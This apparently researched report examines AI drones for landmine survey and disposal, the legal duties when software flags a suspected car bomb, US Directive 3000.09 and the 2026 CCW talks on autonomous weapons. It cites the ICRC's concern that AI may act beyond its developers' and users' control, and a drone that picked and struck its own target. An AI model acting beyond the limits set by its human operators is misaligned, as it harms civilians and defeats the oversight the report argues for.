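At the end of 2024, Ukraine and its international partners estimated that 138,503 square kilometres of land still needed survey, according to Army Recognition's *British Army Tests AI Drone for Landmine Detection*. The United States says it has trained nearly 2,500 deminers for Ukraine. Searching all this land by hand, at 25 square metres a day each, would take them about 6,000 years, so most of it can return to use only through survey.

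While land stays closed, people go without its harvest. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization told the April meeting that by October 2025, more than 3,500 hectares of released land in the Kharkiv and Mykolaiv regions had produced the equivalent of about five million loaves of bread and 1.2 million litres of oil. That is about 1,400 loaves and 340 litres per hectare. At the same yield, leaving the 12 ploughed hectares of our field idle would mean about 17,000 fewer loaves. Waiting can also lead to deaths, because a farmer who needs the income may plough suspected land before anyone has surveyed it.

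The World Food Programme asked at the same meeting whether mine action is too slow, too safe or too expensive. James Cowan, who runs the HALO Trust, welcomed the new standard as "permission to cancel land that the evidence says does not need clearing". HALO's workforce had shrunk from about 11,500 to 7,500 in less than 18 months, so it has to do more with fewer people.

The reply is that released land is useful only if people trust it. UNMAS stresses in its advisory note that residents must see the land as safe, and that their confidence spares deminers the extra clearance they might otherwise do to reassure them. Besides injuring people, an accident on one released field could make farmers abandon others that are safe. Harvests would then be lost, and an attempt to speed up land release would have slowed it down. The Libyan Mine Action Centre raised a related concern about bringing AI into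 national standards while staying accountable to communities. Residents would find it harder to question an AI's score than to question a surveyor about a decision.

Much of this dispute disappears once the drone's task is clear. If software wrongly ranks a mined field as a low priority, people wait longer for it to be cleared, which can be serious, but the field stays marked as dangerous. People walk onto the mines if a software error leads to the field's release. Gasser wants to keep AI out of individual mine detection until research shows its reliability "beyond reasonable doubt". That demand is sensible when land would be released because the software found nothing, but too strict when the software only suggests where a survey team should start.

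### Clearing a route for soldiers

In spring 2026, Britain's defence ministry announced a trial of a drone system for finding munitions. Over several weeks in Essex, 33 Engineer Regiment, which specialises in search and bomb disposal, flew small drones over dozens of replica mines and other munitions on varied terrain. Soldiers then used AI tools to locate and identify the objects in the sensor data. According to Army Recognition, the trial showed that engineers could quickly retrain the software for new threats and places. The ministry planned more trials in 2026.

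Army Recognition gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and the ministry did not specify the sensors. Even a perfect score on a few dozen mines would have proved little about reliability.

A commander may reasonably use such a system anyway. Suppose a unit has a 2% chance of losing a vehicle to a mine if it drives down a lane, and a 5% chance of losing one for each hour it waits within range of enemy artillery. Another hour of searching might halve the risk from mines, but that would remove one percentage point of risk and add five, so the unit should move. On farmland after the fighting, there is no artillery and families will use the ground for decades, so the extra hour of searching is worth taking.

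Soldiers can also cope with what the drone misses by choosing another route or sending a machine ahead. Britain is testing WEEVIL, a vehicle that one operator can drive by remote control from miles away, with a mine plough as wide as the vehicle. The plough goes over the whole lane whether or not the drone reported anything, but a farmer who relies on a map showing no mines may have no such protection.

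A lane that soldiers have opened in this way is not released land, because they searched only well enough to get through. But their later use of it can count as evidence. Under one of UNMAS's examples, surveyors may cancel land that has carried moderate to heavy traffic for several months. This would cover the road surface but not the verges, where nobody drove.

### When software directs the explosion

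When a mine is unsafe to move, deminers usually destroy it by setting off a charge beside it. Rabie and Basto explain that this takes qualified specialists, a cordon and often sandbags or trenches to contain the blast. A robot or drone could place the charge, keeping people away from the mine at the most dangerous moment. If software also chose the target and set off the charge, its errors would have new consequences.

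A robot that acts on a false alarm blows up a harmless object, such as a tin, that a deminer would have dug up. In the hypothetical 25-hectare field with 75 mines, almost four in five explosions would be wasted on false alarms. Explosions also scatter metal fragments, which set off detectors later, and leave toxic residues that can reach groundwater.

The blast may not reveal what was there. If only the robot's own charge goes off, the object may have been harmless, or the charge may have landed too far away to set off a mine. An error of a metre in the mapped position could cause such a miss. The mine might then remain in place with a damaged fuze, while the map shows it as destroyed. A person or another sensor has to inspect the crater before the record is changed.

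New fuzes make automatic disposal more attractive but also more difficult. *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age* (Hewitson and Timtchenko, 2026) includes the example of old TM-62M mines fitted with programmable electronic fuzes, which may react to proximity, magnetism or disturbance, at once or after a delay. Deminers used to check a suspicious object for booby traps by pulling it from a distance, but with these fuzes, an object that does not explode when moved may still be dangerous. These are good reasons to send a machine instead of a person, but a machine that comes close may also set off the device before the cordon is ready. Hewitson and Timtchenko note that humanitarian deminers have not yet met many of the most dangerous combinations, which are mostly still in areas of active fighting.

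The worst error would be to miss a person. Before any explosion, someone must make sure that nobody is within range, including a child behind a hedge or a farmer who has ignored the cordon. Software could help watch the area, but people, like mines, may be present even when the images show none. It is safer to have the software propose a target and the robot place the charge, while a disposal specialist checks the images and the cordon and decides whether to fire.

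Even if the robot destroyed every mine the software found, deminers would still have to search the rest of the ground for mines the software missed.

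## What must happen before a drone's classification leads to an attack?

Deminers can keep a suspect field closed until they know more, but soldiers who face a possible car bomb may have only seconds. The law of armed conflict requires soldiers to have reasonable grounds to believe that the car is a military target, and to check this as far as circumstances allow, before they attack. They must not attack if doing so would cause excessive harm to civilians. No treaty sets a minimum detector score for an attack.

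### The legal duties

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but customary law binds them to most of the same duties. The protocol applies to wars between states, but many car bombs explode in wars against armed groups. Customary law imposes similar duties in those wars, though lawyers disagree about how far the rule on doubt applies.

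| Duty | Main articles | Question about a suspected car bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51, 52 | Is the car a military target, and are the people in it? |
| Treatment of doubt | 50, 52 | Is there still doubt about either? |
| Precautions | 57 | What else can the crew check, and can it stop the car another way? |
| Proportionality | 51, 57 | How many civilians would the attack harm, and for what gain? |
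| Weapons review | 36 | Did anyone establish beforehand that the weapon can be used lawfully? |

Under the principle of distinction, a car is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A car carrying a bomb to a checkpoint meets both conditions. Soldiers must judge the people inside separately. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, so soldiers may attack a driver who knowingly delivers a bomb. Under 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a driver who doesn't know about the bomb is still a protected civilian. Soldiers may still attack the car, but they must count the driver's death as civilian harm. A drone's video doesn't show whether the driver knows about the bomb.

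Under article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 has a similar presumption for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes". Its examples are houses, schools and places of worship, and a family car is much the same kind of object.

People who plan an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" the target. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, warn civilians if circumstances permit, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A separate treaty on mines defines feasible precautions as those "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances. A five-minute phone call is feasible if the car is parked, but not if the car is about to reach a checkpoint.

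Under the rule of **proportionality**, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This test assumes the target is lawful. If the car is harmless, destroying it brings no military advantage to weigh. The law therefore treats the risk of hitting the wrong car and the risk to bystanders as separate questions, while the rule for setting thresholds adds both kinds of death together.

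**Weapons review.** Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For a drone that attacks vehicles by class, reviewers would need to know its miss and false-alarm rates at the chosen threshold, measured in places like those where it will fly. A software update can change both rates, so it may require another review. It is less clear whether the duty covers a program that only suggests targets, because the article applies to a "weapon, means or method of warfare". The United States is not bound by the article but has reviewed its weapons under its own rules since 1974.

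People who disguise a car bomb as civilian traffic may be committing perfidy, the war crime of killing by pretending to have protected status. The other side still has to meet its duties towards civilians.

### How sure must a commander be?

None of these articles sets a percentage for certainty. Courts ask whether the attacker's belief was reasonable. In the 2003 case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person when it is unreasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person is a combatant. Judges therefore consider what the attacker knew at the time and what feasible checks would have added, not what emerged later.

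States disagree about how much doubt is needed before a person must be presumed a civilian. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption in article 50 applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. France made a similar declaration. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to deny any legal presumption of civilian status. Since a revision in July 2023, it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. This brings the American position closer to the protocol, but information can "indicate" a military target while leaving considerable doubt.

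A fixed number would make these judgements easier to compare and challenge. States have already agreed on fixed numbers in the treaty on mines, which requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days. But nobody can measure the chance that a particular car holds a bomb the way a factory can measure how often a mine's timer fails. An official who needs an estimate of 90% to fire could also find reasons to enter that figure. A limit on the software's false-alarm rate would be more workable, because testers could measure that rate on harmless traffic before anyone used the software.

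### Ninety seconds at a checkpoint

Suppose that software flags a car because it rides low. The car is driving at 50 kilometres an hour towards a checkpoint and will reach the last point at which the soldiers can safely stop it in 90 seconds. It is 1,250 metres from that point. The soldiers might use the time like this:

| Time left | Distance left | Action | Duty it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 s | 1,250 m | Ask what set off the flag and whether any intelligence names this car | Verifying the target |
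| 75 s | 1,040 m | Close the barrier, switch on warning lights and move people behind cover | Warning and protecting civilians |
| 45 s | 625 m | Look for armour, passengers and other cars nearby | Verifying the target, proportionality |
| 20 s | 280 m | Fire a warning flare or pull a spike strip across the road | Trying a less harmful method |
| 0 s | 0 m | Fire only if the evidence now makes it reasonable to believe that the car is a bomb | All of them |

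Suppose 80% of bombers and 5% of harmless drivers would ignore the barrier and drive on. Driving on then multiplies the odds that a vehicle holds a bomb by 16. In the hypothetical search of 50,000 vehicles, a flagged vehicle had a 0.2% chance of holding a bomb, which rises to about 3% if its driver ignores the barrier. With a fully reliable tip that one of 200 vehicles holds a bomb, a flagged vehicle had a 32% chance of holding it, which rises to about 88% if the driver ignores the barrier.

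At 3%, the soldiers would have no reasonable basis for believing that the car is a bomb, even though it has set off an alarm and driven through a warning. At 88%, many commanders would fire, and the British declaration would support them. A strict reader of article 50 could reply that a one-in-eight chance of killing a harmless driver still counts as doubt. That reader would also have to accept that seven in eight of these cars would reach the checkpoint with a bomb unless something other than gunfire stopped them.

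If the commander decides to fire, proportionality still matters. A hit may set off the bomb beside other cars, and the car may be carrying children or a driver whom an armed group has forced to make the trip. If a soldier can hit the engine block, that could stop the car with less risk to everyone.

The most useful precautions come before the alarm. Concrete blocks that force drivers to weave at 10 kilometres an hour over the last 250 metres would lengthen that part of the trip from 18 seconds to 90. The soldiers would then have 162 seconds in total instead of 90, and could more easily tell whether a driver who didn't stop in time was unable or unwilling to. A commander who knows that the software often flags harmless cars but sets up a checkpoint without such an obstacle has arguably failed to take a feasible precaution, whatever happens in the final seconds.

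### US Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 2012 and was revised in January 2023. It is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. A December 2023 law requires the department to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change.

The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have explained that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and depends on the weapon, the target and the setting. A commander may exercise judgement without approving each shot, by deciding where, when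 and against what to release a weapon that then finds its own target.

The testing rules require the weapon to work as intended in realistic conditions, against opponents who try to defeat it. If it cannot complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or request operator input. Operators need controls they can understand, including a clear way to switch the weapon off. If machine learning or an update changes how the system behaves, it may have to be tested again.

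Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Two of the three are always the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before use. The Deputy Secretary can waive this review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

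Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior approval. A system that only flags cars at our checkpoint wouldn't need it, because a soldier decides whether to fire. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that independently defend a manned base against sudden attacks, provided they select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. A gun that shoots down incoming rockets fits this exemption. A car with a driver in it is more than equipment, though a force might argue that the exemption also covers a gun that fires at suspected car bombs.

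The directive would therefore do little about the weakest step in the hypothetical, inferring that a car carries a bomb because it rides low. Its testing rules could still help if testers counted how often the system flags ordinary cars and how often soldiers believe those false alarms.

Japan told the UN in May 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons with no human involvement at all, and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The American directive does not rule out such weapons and relies on tests and approvals instead. In practice, the two policies may differ little. A person who releases a drone over a marked area is involved to some degree, so Japan's policy might not exclude a drone that then picks a car by itself.

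### The November 2026 review conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than ten years. The convention has a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, according to the Reuters report *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (Chronicle.lu, 2026).

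Nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate binding rules, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 by the middle of the week, but that figure includes states that were only open to the idea, according to Jurist. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports the campaign's worldwide count as 130. In October, 163 states had voted for a UN resolution that urged CCW members to start negotiating. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

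The UN General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. 日本時事新聞 compares the main proposals with the outcome:

| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
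| Elmer Schialer, Peru's ambassador | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

In the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, states instructed a group of government experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of the law of armed conflict apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put them into practice. The experts will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. Their report must recommend a legal form, including whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. This is a step forward from the group's previous task, which was only to draw up "elements" of an instrument, but the states that want a treaty had asked for much more.

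The word "elaborate" was a concession. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) writes that at about two in the morning, the text on the screen proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and has said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. In a working paper for the conference, the United States argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, used well, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

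ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose behaviour users cannot predict, and restricts the rest. It wants these rules because AI may act beyond the control of its developers and users. Before the conference, it also complained that the experts had only restated general principles. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said that armies are already using the technology and that delay puts civilians at risk.

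The American claim that existing law is enough is partly persuasive in our hypothetical, because firing at a car with a 3% chance of holding a bomb is already unlawful and a new treaty would not make it more so. But the general duties let each state decide how unpredictable a weapon may be, and a ban on unpredictable weapons would give reviewers a rule to enforce before deployment. A treaty would still bind only the states that joined it, and the two that did most to weaken the mandate would probably stay out.

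Its scope is also a problem. Under the elements that the experts agreed in September, a lethal autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks a target without an operator's intervention. This definition excludes attacks in which a person decides on the specific target and the timing, so it would exclude both our checkpoint and the Kabul strike. Rules based on it would cover a drone that picks a car by itself but not software whose classification leads a soldier to fire at one.

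The proposed ban on weapons that target people also has a gap. A drone built to attack vehicles could pass as a weapon against equipment, even though most vehicles on a road have people in them. A proposal by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, seems to close this gap by banning autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice".

### Which limits would stop a false alarm?

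Under the experts' elements, states should also limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and make it possible to switch the weapon off where feasible. They should guard against biased data and excessive trust in machines.

A recent test illustrates an area limit. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone bombed a target it had selected itself, using a map that a person had drawn to show where it could attack. This appears to meet the experts' definition of an autonomous weapon. One successful strike is very weak evidence of reliability, since by the formula for perfect scores the failure rate could still be as high as 95%. To learn how often such a drone attacks the wrong thing, testers would have to put many harmless vehicles inside the area.

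How much each limit helps depends on the traffic. Suppose that 200 harmless cars an hour use a road inside the marked area, that the software mistakes 1% of them for car bombs, and that the drone attacks whatever the software flags. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that each mistake is independent of the others.

| Limits | Chance of attacking at least one harmless car |
|---|---|
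| Marked area, one hour | 87% |
| Marked area, ten minutes | 28% |
| Marked area, one hour, and a supervisor aborts 80% of the mistaken attacks | 33% |
| Marked area, one hour, on a closed road that only two cars enter | 2% |
| Marked area, one hour, lorries with visible armour only (the software mistakes one car in 10,000 for one) | 2% |

Limiting a drone's attacks to a marked area does not protect civilians inside that area. The limit works on the closed road because hardly any civilians are left there. Soldiers may be able to create an area with so few civilians at the edge of a minefield or along an evacuated front line. A checkpoint exists because civilians use the road, so the same limit would give them almost no protection there.

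A force could permit the drone to attack only lorries with visible armour. This would spare nearly all ordinary cars, but the drone would never attack a bomb in an ordinary saloon. Listing "car bomb" as a permitted class instead would not limit anything, because any vehicle misclassified as a car bomb would count as a permitted target.

Limiting the drone's flight time exposes fewer cars to the software's mistakes and makes the marked area less likely to go out of date. A road that was empty when the commander drew the map may be full of people fleeing an hour later, and a drone still using that map cannot detect that carrying out its instructions has become unlawful.

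The duty to cancel an attack when the target turns out to be civilian has little effect if no one can call the weapon back. An abort link, a radio link to the weapon, makes cancelling possible until a missile is about to hit, but only if a supervisor is watching the right picture and has the authority to act. If the enemy jams the signal, the drone can either carry on alone or break off. Carrying on removes the safeguard, while breaking off lets any opponent with a jammer protect real car bombs. For attacks on cars among civilian traffic, breaking off is the safer rule, because soldiers at a checkpoint still have a barrier to protect them.

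After a mistaken attack, a log would let investigators find the mistake, and it may prevent another if someone reads it and raises the threshold. Besides the software data that a demining record needs, the log would have to include the intelligence and its age, the boundaries of the area, and what each person saw and approved. Forces that lay mines already have to keep a similar record of where they put them, so that someone can find the mines later.

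These limits would do little to prevent an attack based on a false alarm that a soldier believes. If software wrongly flags a white saloon on an open road and a person approves the attack, it can go ahead because the car is inside the area, the flight is within its time limit and the link is working. The checkpoint table lists the measures that could still save the driver: asking for the basis of the flag, putting up a barrier, and letting someone object.

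### Who answers for a mistaken attack?

The September elements state that responsibility for using these weapons cannot pass to machines. Which people are responsible depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The tip was wrong, and nobody checked it | Intelligence staff | Source, date and checks |
| The software raised more false alarms than expected | Developers and testers | Test conditions, version and threshold |
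| The marked area included a busy road | The commander who drew it | Map and traffic reports |
| The crew overlooked passengers | The operator and supervisor | Video and messages |
| The force used the system in an unsuitable place | The officials who approved it | Weapons review and limits on use |

The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a person or a program made the error. But a mistaken attack does not always break the law. If it was reasonable to believe the target was lawful and the crew took the feasible precautions, the state may owe nothing, although it can choose to pay the victim's family without admitting fault.

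Criminal liability is harder to establish. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the crime is "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians. A commander who honestly believes a false alarm does not intend to attack a civilian, even if a more careful person would have doubted it. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but software cannot commit a crime, so this rule does not cover its errors. Armed forces can discipline their members for carelessness that falls short of a crime, but only if they are willing to, and the Pentagon punished no one after the Kabul strike.

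Families could try to sue the manufacturer. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court decision shields contractors that built equipment to the government's reasonably precise specifications and warned it of dangers they knew about. A company might still be liable if it hid poor test results, but families would first have to find out that software was involved, and which version.

Responsibility can be spread so widely that nobody is held accountable. The analyst may have passed on a tip in good faith, the developer may have met the specification, and the soldier may have trusted a system that senior officials had approved. Test results weaken these defences. If a commander has read that the software flags 1% of harmless cars, and sends a drone to attack flagged cars on a road that 200 harmless cars will use in the next hour, the death of a harmless driver is the expected result. A court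 could treat such an attack as reckless or indiscriminate, and the Galić judges accepted that recklessness can be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

A commander who never saw a system's false-alarm rate can more easily claim an honest mistake, which gives armed forces a reason not to measure it. The duty to review weapons is supposed to remove that excuse. It would do so more reliably if reviewers approved only systems with a measured false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, and if every commander who used a system received that figure.
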